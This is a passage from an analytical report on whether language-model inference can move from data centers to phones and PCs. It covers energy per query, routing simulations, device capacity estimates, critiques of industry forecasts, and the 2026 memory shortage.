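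Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes, because power is energy per second. With the same 4-bit model, the iPhone scored about seven times as high as the M4 Max on this measure, mainly because it drew so little power during its 37 seconds of work. Accuracy per joule is more informative because it counts the total energy, and by that measure the phone was about twice as efficient.

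Data-center chips were more efficient than the M4 Max even when each served only one request. NVIDIA's B200 had 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. SambaNova's SN40L had 6.5 to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule.

The B200's 1.4-fold lead is uncertain. Dividing the Qwen3 models' accuracy by their accuracy per watt implies a power draw of about 350 watts for the M4 Max and 250 for the B200, but a desktop chip is unlikely to draw more power than one of NVIDIA's largest accelerators. Elsewhere, the paper gives 145 watts as the lowest power among its machines, presumably for the Mac, and its phone appendix puts the M4 Max at 240. If the real figure was close to 145 watts, the M4 Max would have beaten the B200 in accuracy per watt and at least matched it per joule.

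Batching makes a much larger difference. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests on the B200 from 1 to 64, accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold, depending on the model. With Qwen3 8B, energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The chip drew 883 watts instead of 255, but it shared that power among 64 requests.

With batching, the B200 got about 28 times as much accuracy per joule from Qwen3 8B as the M4 Max did. If the M4 Max really drew 145 watts, the B200 would still get about 11 times as much. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say they used single requests in their main comparison to isolate the hardware, and they acknowledge that this understates the cloud's efficiency. They suggest that a personal device might batch requests from several of its own apps, but they did not test this.

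### The routing simulation

The researchers then simulated a day in which users sent 80.2 million queries. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss-20b ran on M4 Max machines, one request at a time. Qwen3-235B ran on NVIDIA's H200 in batches of 16. A perfect router sent each query to the smallest model that could answer it, and 80.7% of the queries stayed local.

| Router | Energy saved | Computing saved | Cost saved |
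|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The savings are relative to sending everything to Qwen3-235B. The results for imperfect routers follow almost entirely from multiplication:

**saving ≈ router accuracy × saving with a perfect router**

For example, 0.8 × 80.4% = 64.3%. The simulation assumes that every query the router gets wrong goes to the cloud model, so a mistake wastes energy but never produces a worse answer. Real routers also make the opposite mistake and leave a hard query with a local model that fails. The study's claim that answer quality does not suffer is therefore an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding.

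Router accuracy is also a misleading measure here. Local models could answer 80.7% of the queries, so a router that kept every query local would choose correctly between local and cloud 80.7% of the time, but would give users a bad answer to nearly one query in five.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues consider 80% a realistic target and cite earlier routers that reached 70 to 85%. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) found similar accuracy on a different decision, sorting queries by type of task. The best small model that users could host themselves was right 78% of the time, below the study's preset minimum of 85%.

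The source of the savings matters more than the router's accuracy. The researchers say that most of the saving comes from using smaller models rather than more efficient hardware. A cloud company could run the same small models in large batches in its own data centers, and the study's batching results imply that this would use much less energy than running them on personal devices. The simulation is therefore good evidence for sending easy queries to small models, but it gives no energy-based reason to run those models on a Mac. Running them there would free data-center capacity, but the share of queries moved doesn't show how much, because some queries need more computing than others.

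*Routing Without Training* (2026) describes CARGO, a later method that avoids one weakness of ordinary routers by running the local model first. The model answers each query several times from differently worded prompts. If the answers agree, the query stays on the device; otherwise it goes to the cloud. CARGO stops prompting the model once it has enough evidence, and the user can set roughly what share of queries go to the cloud. It outperformed other methods that need no training and, in several settings, trained routers.

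Comparing repeated answers supplies the kind of evidence that *The Routing Plateau* found missing, but generating them takes time and energy. On the iPhone in the Stanford test, three attempts at 37 seconds each would take almost two minutes. Agreement can also mislead, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Conversations and agents

The main test leaves out tasks in which a model takes many steps, such as searching the web or repairing software. Saad-Falcon and colleagues added a small test with 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, and 80 from Terminal-Bench 2, in which a model works through a computer's command line. They ran the same open-weight models on the M4 Max and on a server with eight NVIDIA H100s:

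| Benchmark | Model | Eight H100s | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GAIA | Qwen3 30B | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | gpt-oss-120b | 30.4% | 28.2% |

The M4 Max scored 2.2 points lower in every case, which is within the margin of error for so few tasks. It ran compressed versions of the models to fit them into its memory, so the result suggests that compression did little harm. The experiment, which the researchers call a sanity check, does not compare local models with the best cloud models, because neither machine ran one. The M4 Max was also about 11 times slower than the server. With MiniMax-M2.5, the server got 2.5 times as much accuracy per joule on GAIA and three times as much on Terminal-Bench.

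Newer local models do much better on such tasks. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a later project from the same group, reports 55.7% on GAIA for Qwen3.5 35B, though some of the improvement may come from different agent software. Qwen3.5 122B had the best average across the project's eight benchmarks, at 80.3%, but at 4 bits it takes up 61 gigabytes, which again requires an expensive machine. No model led on every benchmark. Saad-Falcon and Narayan conclude that local models handle chat and simple retrieval almost as well as cloud models, which are still better at coding and tasks in a web browser.

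Conversations also make routing harder. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes each routing decision as a bet on how difficult a request will turn out to be. The conversation history builds up wherever the model is running, so a poor early choice affects later turns. Switching to the cloud partway through means sending it that history, which the cloud model then has to process.

Another approach is to split a single task between the local and cloud models. In Minions, an earlier project that Saad-Falcon and Narayan review, a cloud model breaks a question about long documents into small, simple subtasks. The local model runs these in parallel on short sections of text, and the cloud model combines the results. On benchmarks that included financial reports, this achieved 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o, the cloud model, at less than a fifth of the cost. A cheaper version, in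 which the two models exchange messages, achieved 87.9% at about a thirtieth of the cost. The local model processes most of the text, which suits a device with a fast NPU, but every task still needs a connection to the cloud model.

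## How much of the world's inference could run on devices

Personal devices could answer a large share of people's requests to language models and still do only a tiny share of the world's AI computing, because requests vary enormously in size and phones are best at the small ones. Forecasts of on-device AI rarely specify whether they count requests or computing. A forecast that devices will take over much of inference can therefore be right even if another is right that almost all of it will stay in data centers.

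### Four ways to measure the share

The simplest measure is the share of requests, the percentage of prompts that devices handle without a server. The Stanford study's 88.7% belongs here, though it counts the queries local models could answer rather than those they do answer. The share of tokens takes the length of each request into account. The share of arithmetic also accounts for the size of the model, because each active parameter takes part in two operations per token:

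**operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens**

The fourth measure is data-center work avoided. It compares the cloud's workload with what it would have been if devices had run no inference, so it is the most directly relevant to how many accelerators the world needs.

Suppose people make 100 requests. Devices handle 80 of them, using a model with 3 billion active parameters and 500 tokens per request. The other 20 are harder and go to a cloud model with 100 billion active parameters, which uses 5,000 tokens per request.

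| Measure | Devices | Total | Devices' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Tokens | 40,000 | 140,000 | 29% |
| Arithmetic (trillion operations) | 240 | 20,240 | 1.2% |
| Data-center work avoided (trillion operations) | 8,000 | 28,000 | 29% |

The last row assumes that all 100 requests would otherwise have gone to the large model. Every token would then have taken the same amount of work, so the share of work avoided equals the devices' share of tokens. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the devices' share of requests at 80%.

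| Change | Tokens | Arithmetic | Work avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Cloud requests take 500 tokens | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Cloud requests take 50,000 tokens | 3.8% | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| Cloud requests take 500,000 tokens | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| The small model reasons for 5,000 tokens where the large one would need 500 | 80% | 11% | 29% |
| The cloud would have used a 10-billion-parameter model for the easy requests | 29% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

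The last row matters because cloud companies can also save money by sending easy requests to small models. If they already do this, devices would save much less computing than the Stanford routing simulation suggested.

### Long reasoning and agents

Deloitte cites an NVIDIA estimate that "long thinking" takes over 100 times as much computing as a simple request like summarizing an email. That is roughly the ratio between 50,000 and 500 tokens in the table. If only 1% of requests were 100 times as long as the rest and ran on the same model, they would take about as much computing as the other 99% combined.

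AI agents make requests longer still because they work through many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Few people use agents this heavily, so the figure shows how quickly demand can grow rather than how much the public uses.

Data centers are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Devices could answer as many requests as before and still lose share of inference if cloud requests became longer.

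Long tasks need a lot of memory. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the HBM on data-center accelerators with cached keys and values, so servers have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or storage. A phone has far less memory, and long tasks would also be slow. At the rate the hot iPhone sustained in the March test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 35 minutes to write 50,000 tokens. Much of an agent's work is reading, which an NPU does faster, but a small model may also need more attempts to finish the task.

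Some agent software runs on the user's computer but sends its prompts to a cloud model. The device opens files and clicks buttons while the data center does nearly all the inference. Counts of people who run agents on their PCs can therefore greatly overstate on-device inference.

### What a billion phones could supply

Memory bandwidth gives a first estimate of supply. At 60 gigabytes a second each, about what Cai and colleagues measured on a Xiaomi 15, a billion phones would have as much bandwidth as 18 million of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators:

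**1 billion × 60 GB/s ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 18 million**

Comparing arithmetic throughput, which suits prefill, gives a lower figure than comparing memory bandwidth, which suits decode. The Xiaomi's NPU reached about 16 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so a billion such NPUs would match roughly 8 million H100s.

Both are nominal figures, and most of that capacity disappears in use:

| Condition | Factor | Equivalent H100s |
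|---|---|---|
| Nominal bandwidth of a billion phones | | 18 million |
| Each H100 serves 64 users at once and each phone serves one | ÷ 7.5 | 2.4 million |
| The phones are hot and run 41.5% below their best speed | × 0.585 | 1.4 million |
| They run for eight hours a night on a charger | × 0.33 | 470,000 |
| Or they run for 22 minutes a day on 10% of a charge | × 0.015 | 21,000 |

The last two rows are alternatives. The batching factor comes from the earlier example of Llama 3 8B with 4,096 tokens of context per user. With 500 tokens, the factor would be about 32 because the server would spend less time reading caches, and the phones would match even fewer H100s. However, Chen found that a fast accelerator falls further short of its nominal bandwidth than a slow one, which could double or triple the number of H100s the phones match.

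Devices lose more capacity to idle time than to anything else. A server can process other users' requests when one user is inactive, but a phone sits idle until its owner uses it. Running phones all night would require eight hours of work for each one. Some of it could be the owner's own, such as indexing photos, but most would have to come from strangers, which raises the same consent and privacy problems as Tesla's parked-car proposal.

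The 22 minutes come from the March test, in which the iPhone used 5% of its battery in 11 minutes. In 22 minutes, it could write about 32,000 tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, or 64 answers of 500 tokens, which is more than most people ask for. Phones therefore have plenty of capacity for their owners' short requests, even though a billion phones do the work of only 21,000 H100s. This comparison assumes that the H100s run the same small model very efficiently.

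A billion phones is also a high estimate for 2026. Google's built-in model was available on 140 million devices in April, and Apple does not appear to have published a comparable figure. ABI Research's *On-Device AI Chipset Shipments by Workload* (2025) forecast much larger numbers for chips, with 1.3 billion on-device AI chips shipping in 2025 and 2.3 billion a year by 2030. The 2025 figure is about the number of phones sold worldwide in a year, so it probably includes many chips that can't run a useful language model.

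Chip counts can be even more misleading outside phones and PCs. ABI Research's *TinyML AI Chipset Shipments to Top 4.1 Billion by 2031* (2026) forecasts billions of tiny AI chips for sensors and industrial equipment, with total revenue of $7.8 billion. That is under $2 a chip, and a processor that can run a chatbot costs far more.

PCs and cars would not add much inference capacity. A hundred million thin laptops at 136 gigabytes a second would have the nominal bandwidth of 4 million H100s. But if each ran a model for an hour a day, together they would match only about 23,000 H100s, because they would be idle the rest of the day and H100s can process many requests in a batch. The roughly 5 million Teslas with AI4 computers would add the nominal bandwidth of about 900,000 H100s, assuming 300 gigabytes a second for each computer's two chips.

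### Comparison with data centers

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from financial reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The stock is measured in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips to H100s by performance. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the total in January 2026 was over 15 million, drawing more than 10 gigawatts.

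The total has grown since then. If it increased 2.6-fold during 2026, it would be near 40 million by the end of the year. At 3.3-fold, Epoch AI's average annual growth rate since 2022, it would be about 50 million. After correcting for batching and heat, a billion phones running day and night would equal 1.4 million H100s, although their nominal bandwidth is impressive beside either total. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

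Deloitte expected inference to account for about two thirds of AI computing in 2026, or roughly 27 million of 40 million H100-equivalents. A billion phones using 10% of a charge each day would add less than 0.1% to that, and running them on chargers every night would add 1.7%. Data-center chips are not always busy, and if they did useful work half the time, the phones' relative contribution would double but still be small.

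### Deloitte's forecast

In late 2025, Deloitte predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026, measured by the amount of arithmetic, would take place in data centers or on companies' own high-end servers, not on PCs and phones. Deloitte did not calculate a figure for devices. It relied mainly on a market analysis and on a technical judgment that NPUs are powerful enough only for "one-shot" tasks, such as summarizing an email.

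Deloitte expected AI computing to shift from training to inference, which it estimated at a third of the total in 2023 and half in 2025. It argued that reasoning and further training after the initial run were increasing demand faster than chips were improving, so it disagreed with analysts who thought the shift would favor cheaper chips and reduce the need for data centers. For 2026, it forecast sales of over $50 billion for chips optimized for inference and over $200 billion for expensive general-purpose chips. It put the market for chips in drones, robots and self-driving vehicles at under $5 billion.

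The spending figures support the forecast. Deloitte values the NPU in a phone or PC at a few dollars to tens of dollars. At $10 each, the NPUs in 500 million devices would cost $5 billion, about 2% of the combined market for data-center chips. Spending is only a rough guide to computing, though. The chip comes with the phone and is idle for most of the day, so the devices' share of actual computing is even smaller.

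Deloitte also said that long reasoning can be "overkill" for most consumer uses. Devices could therefore handle many requests while doing very little of the total computation. The firm named no outside sponsor for the forecast.

### Access Partnership's forecast

By contrast, *AI beyond data centers* (2025), from the consulting firm Access Partnership, projects that demand for inference in 2030 will exceed data-center supply by 130%, and proposes that devices fill the gap. It puts demand at 32.8 quettaFLOPs (quetta means 10³⁰) and supply at 14.1, which leaves a shortfall of 18.7, or 57% of demand.

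Access Partnership defines a FLOP as an operation per second, but the totals can't be per-second rates. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the shortfall would then require 9 quadrillion H100s. The numbers make sense as operations per year, and the title of the report's main chart calls them annual. On that reading, the shortfall equals about 300 million H100s running nonstop.

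The firm estimated supply by multiplying data centers' total power capacity by the share of their work devoted to AI and by the computing that chips deliver per gigawatt. It then subtracted 40% for training. It counted only capacity that operators had publicly committed to build. A forecast of this kind will nearly always show a supply shortfall several years ahead, because companies have not yet announced everything they will build.

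The demand estimate starts from a 2023 McKinsey projection that generative AI's demand for computing would grow 125-fold between 2024 and 2030, to 25 quettaFLOPs. The appendix assumes that generative AI makes up 40% of all demand for AI computing and that training takes 10 to 25% of the total. Those assumptions put inference demand at 47 to 56 quettaFLOPs, well above the published 32.8. The published number would fit if generative AI made up 60% of demand, so the appendix may have swapped the shares of generative AI and other AI.

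A larger problem is that Access Partnership never estimates what devices could supply. The appendix treats the gap as the amount of computing that "could be offloaded from data centers". In the terms used here, it measures data-center work avoided and assumes devices can take on as much of that work as the forecast requires.

A rough check suggests that phones can't make up the shortfall. Split among a billion phones, it comes to 593 trillion operations a second for each one, day and night, or 37 times what the Xiaomi's NPU achieved. Replacing a 100-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one cuts the arithmetic for the same request 33-fold, but every phone would still have to run its NPU slightly above full speed without a break. And when a phone is generating text rather than processing a prompt, its memory can supply enough 4-bit weights for only about 0.24 trillion operations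 a second.

The regional figures have another weakness. Access Partnership projects that data centers in Latin America and in Sub-Saharan Africa will fall short of regional demand by 98%, but people there can use servers in other regions, as many already do, with somewhat longer delays. Phones in poorer countries also tend to have less memory, which limits how much of a regional gap they could fill.

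The energy savings are just as doubtful. The report claims that moving inference to devices cuts power use by about 90%, citing Axios' *Moving AI compute to phones massively reduces power use, study finds* (2025). That article describes academic research in partnership with Qualcomm, the phone-chip maker, which compared a Galaxy S24 with servers on Google's Colab service. Qualcomm (2025) acknowledges that the study's scope was small and that the cloud inference was not optimized. Batching alone cut energy per query more than tenfold in the Stanford test, so a comparison without it greatly favors the phone.

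### Who paid for it

Neither the report nor the November 2025 press release, Access Partnership's *Hybrid AI Infrastructure Needed by 2030 to Meet AI Compute Demand* (2025), names a sponsor. But Qualcomm commissioned Access Partnership's later report on South Korea, *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), which makes a similar argument. It projects that the country's demand for inference could grow 30-fold by 2030 and leave an 86% gap in capacity. It recommends investing about $18 billion over ten years in "distributed AI", a term that also covers companies' own servers.

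According to a disclaimer, Qualcomm supplied no additional data and does not endorse the estimates. The later commission doesn't prove that Qualcomm paid for the global report, but Qualcomm would benefit from the report's conclusion. NVIDIA has the opposite interest because it sells data-center chips. Its claim about long reasoning appears in both forecasts. Deloitte uses the hundredfold figure to argue that the world needs the planned data centers, while Access Partnership quotes the same figure from NVIDIA's chief executive to argue that data centers won't be enough.

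### Other estimates from 2026

In *Agents at the Edge*, Mainelli and Ma (2026) of the research firm IDC conclude that the first wave of AI devices did not move much inference out of the cloud. They blame overpromised features, software developers who ignored the NPU, cost savings that never materialized, and cloud models that remained far better. They are more hopeful about agents. Over time, they expect devices to handle continuous perception and coordinate agents, while the cloud does the heavy reasoning. They don't quantify this split, but it would let devices take part in many tasks while doing little of the computation.

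Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* examines the data-center side of the shortage that Access Partnership predicts. It models what would happen if all the world's AI chips served one large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, and concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. Epoch AI expects the shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper ones. Some of those could run on phones, but cloud companies can serve them too.

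| Forecast | What it measures | Devices' share | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | arithmetic, judged partly from spending | close to zero in 2026 | none named |
| Access Partnership, world | data-center work avoided, set equal to the shortfall | up to 57% in 2030 | none named |
| Access Partnership, South Korea | shortfall for devices and local servers to fill | up to 86% in 2030 | Qualcomm |
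| Mainelli and Ma | which tasks run where | no number | none named |
| Epoch AI | whether AI chips can meet demand | no number | none named |

### A range for 2026 and 2030

None of these forecasts gives all four shares, so the ranges below are based on stated assumptions. They cover only requests to language models. They exclude the large amount of inference done by driving computers, because a car could not send that work to a data center, so doing it in the car doesn't reduce data-center work.

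| | 2026, low | 2026, high | 2030, low | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | | |
| Requests handled on devices | 5% | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| Tokens per device request | 100 | 300 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per cloud request | 5,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Active parameters on devices | 2 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion | 4 billion |
| Active parameters in the cloud | 100 billion | 50 billion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
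| **Results** | | | | |
| Share of tokens | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Share of arithmetic | 0.002% | 0.3% | 0.005% | 2% |
| Data-center work avoided, at most | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2% | 23% |

The share of requests that devices handle in 2026 is the least certain assumption, because companies do not publish it. If 400 million phones each handled five short requests a day and cloud services handled 10 billion a day, devices would handle 17% of the total. The result also depends on whether a suggested reply or a summarized notification counts as a request. Many such features exist only because they are free to run, and without a local model nobody would send those requests to a server.

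The most likely values are well inside these ranges. In 2026, devices probably handle around a tenth of requests, under 1% of tokens and a few hundredths of a percent of the arithmetic. By 2030, they might handle a third of requests, about 2% of tokens and 0.1% of the arithmetic. Devices would then spare data centers at most about 2% of their work, and less if the cloud would have used small models for the same requests.

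In the high case for 2030, someone who made 15 requests a day at 2,000 tokens each would need 30,000 tokens a day. With a 4-billion-parameter model, that would use about a quarter of an iPhone 16 Pro's charge, so phones would have to become more efficient or PCs would have to run much of the inference.

The length of cloud tasks affects the result more than anything else. In the high case for 2030, raising it from 10,000 tokens to 50,000 cuts the devices' share of tokens from 23% to 6%, even though they still handle 60% of requests. Better small models would let devices answer more requests, but people tend to give large models longer tasks as those models improve. The devices' share of tokens and arithmetic could rise well above these estimates only if they ran many of the long tasks. A PC with 128 gigabytes of memory can already run some of them, but few people own one.

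Apple, Google and Microsoft can move billions of short requests between the cloud and devices by changing a default, because most people will use whatever model their phone or PC selects. If cloud computing were expensive, these companies would have a reason to run more requests locally, provided enough customers could afford devices with the memory to run the models.

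## The 2026 memory shortage and whether device memory is independent of HBM

Phones, PCs and cars can run models without HBM and its difficult packaging, but their memory still competes with HBM for manufacturing capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM and most LPDDR, and they use the same wafers and clean rooms for both. In 2026 AI data centers bought so much memory of every kind that prices reached about four and a half times their level of a year earlier. By the third quarter, phone makers were shipping about a fifth fewer phones.

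### What HBM and LPDDR share

Memory makers build DRAM on silicon wafers, thin discs that they cut into dies. HBM and LPDDR dies have different designs, so a maker can't turn one into the other, but it can choose which to put on its next wafers. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), which summarizes an analysis by the market-research firm TrendForce, notes that HBM3E competes for production capacity with DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs. LPDDR depends on the same capacity.

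HBM and LPDDR differ mostly in the later stages of manufacturing, stacking and packaging. LPDDR needs no interposer, so a shortage of interposers would delay accelerators without affecting phones.

A shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where wafers are processed, affects both HBM and device memory. Micron's chief executive said in *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that the industry needed more clean-room space and that building it was taking longer. Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory by the end of 2028, and supply from New York in 2030 or later. Until new factories open, makers can increase output mainly by fitting more bits on each wafer, and any wafer they use for HBM is unavailable for phones.

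### How many wafers HBM displaces

Micron puts the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at 3 to 1, which means a gigabyte of HBM takes as many wafers as three gigabytes of DDR5. S&P Global (2026) reports a later Micron statement that the ratio is above three and rises with each generation of HBM.

Larger dies explain part of the ratio. Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* says HBM dies are 35 to 45% larger than comparable DRAM dies, but that alone would displace only about 1.4 gigabytes per gigabyte of HBM. Much of the rest presumably comes from stacking defects.

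If HBM makes up a share *h* of all the DRAM bits produced, and *r* is the trade ratio, its share of wafers is:

**wafer share = r × h ÷ (r × h + 1 − h)**

If HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, it would need 25% of the wafers to supply 10% of the bits. If it takes four times as many, it would need 31%. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. At a ratio of three, the wafer area used for that memory could have produced about 240 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 20 phones with 12 gigabytes each. This assumes that LPDDR, the DRAM used in phones, needs about as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5.

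Other products also compete for those wafers, and in 2026 some were more lucrative than HBM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an October estimate by Counterpoint Research of about $2 per gigabit for DRAM, with HBM4 heading toward $4. If a wafer yields three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, the capacity that produces $4 of HBM could produce $6 of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce predicted in October 2025 that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E early in 2026 and that makers might shift capacity back to DDR5.

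That shift would not have helped phone makers much, because servers use DDR5 too. In September, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) described memory makers moving capacity to both server DRAM and HBM. Device memory competes with both for wafers, so a fall in HBM demand alone might not make it cheaper.

### Data centers that buy phone memory

Data centers also buy LPDDR itself. Micron says its LPDDR server modules use a third of the power of DDR modules. NVIDIA pairs its accelerators with its own CPUs, which prepare data and run ordinary software. Both the current CPU, Grace, and its successor, Vera, use LPDDR5X. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA designed the Vera system with 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, three times as much as the previous generation. DIGITIMES calculated in April 2026 that a full rack would hold more than 50 terabytes, about as much as 4,500 premium phones.

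*Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026* (The Star, November 2025) reported a warning from analysts at Counterpoint that NVIDIA's demand would be more than the industry could handle.

By June 2026, even NVIDIA could not get enough LPDDR. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) found that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron planned to supply only about 60% of what NVIDIA needed for 2027. NVIDIA halved the memory in each Vera Rubin module to build more modules. TrendForce says NVIDIA's total demand did not fall, so the cut left no extra memory for phones.

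The change also saved NVIDIA's customers money. A GF Securities estimate cited by TrendForce put the LPDDR5X in NVIDIA's VR200 system at about $1.2 million before the cut and $586,000 after it. If the first figure is for a full rack with about 55 terabytes, the price was roughly $22 a gigabyte.

NVIDIA was on course to become the world's largest buyer of LPDDR, ahead of Apple and Samsung's phone division, according to *Nvidia Vera CPU strains LPDDR supply as AI servers tap phone memory* (Wang, 2026). TrendForce thinks AI servers could overtake phones as the largest market for LPDDR between 2028 and 2030.

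### Prices in 2026

In July 2025, TrendForce (2025) still expected the supply of LPDDR5X to improve in 2026. Instead, contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, rose every quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | Memory | Rise from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | LPDDR5X | 58–63% |
| Second | LPDDR4X, an older type | 70–75% |
| Second | LPDDR5X | 78–83% |
| Third | all mobile DRAM | 8–13% |
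| Fourth (forecast) | all conventional DRAM | 10–15% |

The first-quarter figure comes from Wccftech (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), published in May. TrendForce had earlier forecast a higher second-quarter figure for mobile DRAM, 93 to 98%. The third-quarter figure is a projection from TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). At the midpoints, a gigabyte of LPDDR5X would cost about 3.2 times as much in the third quarter as at the end of 2025 (1.605 × 1.805 × 1.105).

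Two other estimates cover a full year and agree closely. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) says memory costs rose about 350%. Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter, to almost $200 billion, while bits shipped rose only 4%. This implies that the price per bit also rose about 350% (4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times as high).

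Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte. If phone makers pay roughly the average, the memory in a 12-gigabyte phone costs about $180. At the earlier price, which Counterpoint gives as 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, the same memory would have cost $19 to $29.

Cloud companies can absorb such prices more easily than phone makers can. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by half in 2027, so their spending on memory and flash would more than double.

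Memory makers have earned record profits from device buyers too. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's phone and PC unit was its only unit to ship less memory in the latest quarter.

### Fewer phones, and less memory in many of them

Before the shortage, phones were gaining memory quickly. Micron reported that 59% of flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025 had 12 gigabytes, more than twice the share a year earlier. TrendForce's May report showed that this trend had partly reversed. High-end phones were settling on 12 gigabytes as 16-gigabyte versions grew rarer, mid-range phones were going back to 8, and most entry-level models were settling at around 4.

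TrendForce nevertheless expected the average phone of 2026 to have 8.5 gigabytes of memory, 10% more than in 2025. Makers are dropping phones with 2 or 3 gigabytes and building fewer cheap ones, so the average can rise even while many phone models lose memory. The expected average is still well below the 12 gigabytes that Apple's and Google's newest AI features require.

Some makers of cheap phones have turned to memory chips salvaged from old devices. udn's *TrendForce指出DRAM高價常態化推升拆機料 2027年於手機占比達7-9%* reports that these chips are in 3 to 4% of phones in 2026 and may be in 7 to 9% in 2027. Most are 4-gigabyte LPDDR4X chips in 4G phones that sell for under 1,299 yuan (roughly $180).

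The fall in sales came suddenly. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* cites estimates by the research firm Omdia that shipments fell 6% in the second quarter and 20% in the third. IDC puts the third-quarter fall at 22%, the largest it has recorded. IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026) gives IDC's figures by maker:

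| Maker | Q3 2025 (millions) | Q3 2026 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 61.4 | 57.8 | −5.8% |
| Apple | 59.7 | 57.3 | −4.0% |
| Xiaomi | 43.4 | 30.7 | −29.2% |
| OPPO | 39.1 | 25.6 | −34.5% |
| vivo | 27.9 | 19.1 | −31.5% |
| Others | 96.0 | 64.8 | −32.5% |
| **Total** | **327.3** | **255.3** | **−22.0%** |

Samsung and Apple account for only 6 million of the 72 million lost sales. They sell many of the phones that can run the newest AI features, so sales of those phones have probably fallen much less than total sales. The shortage mainly hurts buyers of cheaper phones. The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026) reports that Xiaomi cut back on lower-priced devices and some foreign markets to protect its margins, and that Counterpoint expects makers to keep reducing production and the number of models.

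Phones already in use keep their memory, so the shortage does not reduce existing on-device capacity. It slows the growth of that capacity because people replace their phones less often and many new mid-range models have too little memory. TrendForce notes that phone brands are responding with services that rely more on the cloud. The shortage, which data centers helped cause, may therefore move some inference from phones back to data centers.

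PCs and cars face the same competition for memory. Microsoft's 8-gigabyte laptops and Tesla's decision to reduce the memory planned for AI4.5 were partly responses to high prices. GDDR, used in gaming cards and Tesla's current cars, is also affected. According to Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026), memory makers are phasing out GDDR6, while AI chips account for much of the demand for its successor, GDDR7.

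### Whether devices use memory efficiently

Moving inference to phones would be an inefficient way to save DRAM. Raising the memory of a billion phones from 8 gigabytes to 12 takes 4 billion gigabytes. At a 3-to-1 ratio, the same wafers could produce 1.3 billion gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 17 million H100s. By the earlier estimate, the phones would do the work of only about 470,000 H100s, even if they all ran a model for eight hours a night.

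The comparison somewhat favors servers, because phone owners also use the extra memory for other apps and a server needs ordinary memory in addition to HBM. But the gap is about 35-fold, mainly because phones can't batch requests and sit idle for much of the day. On-device inference makes better use of memory that people would have bought anyway than of memory added for AI.

### The outlook in late 2026

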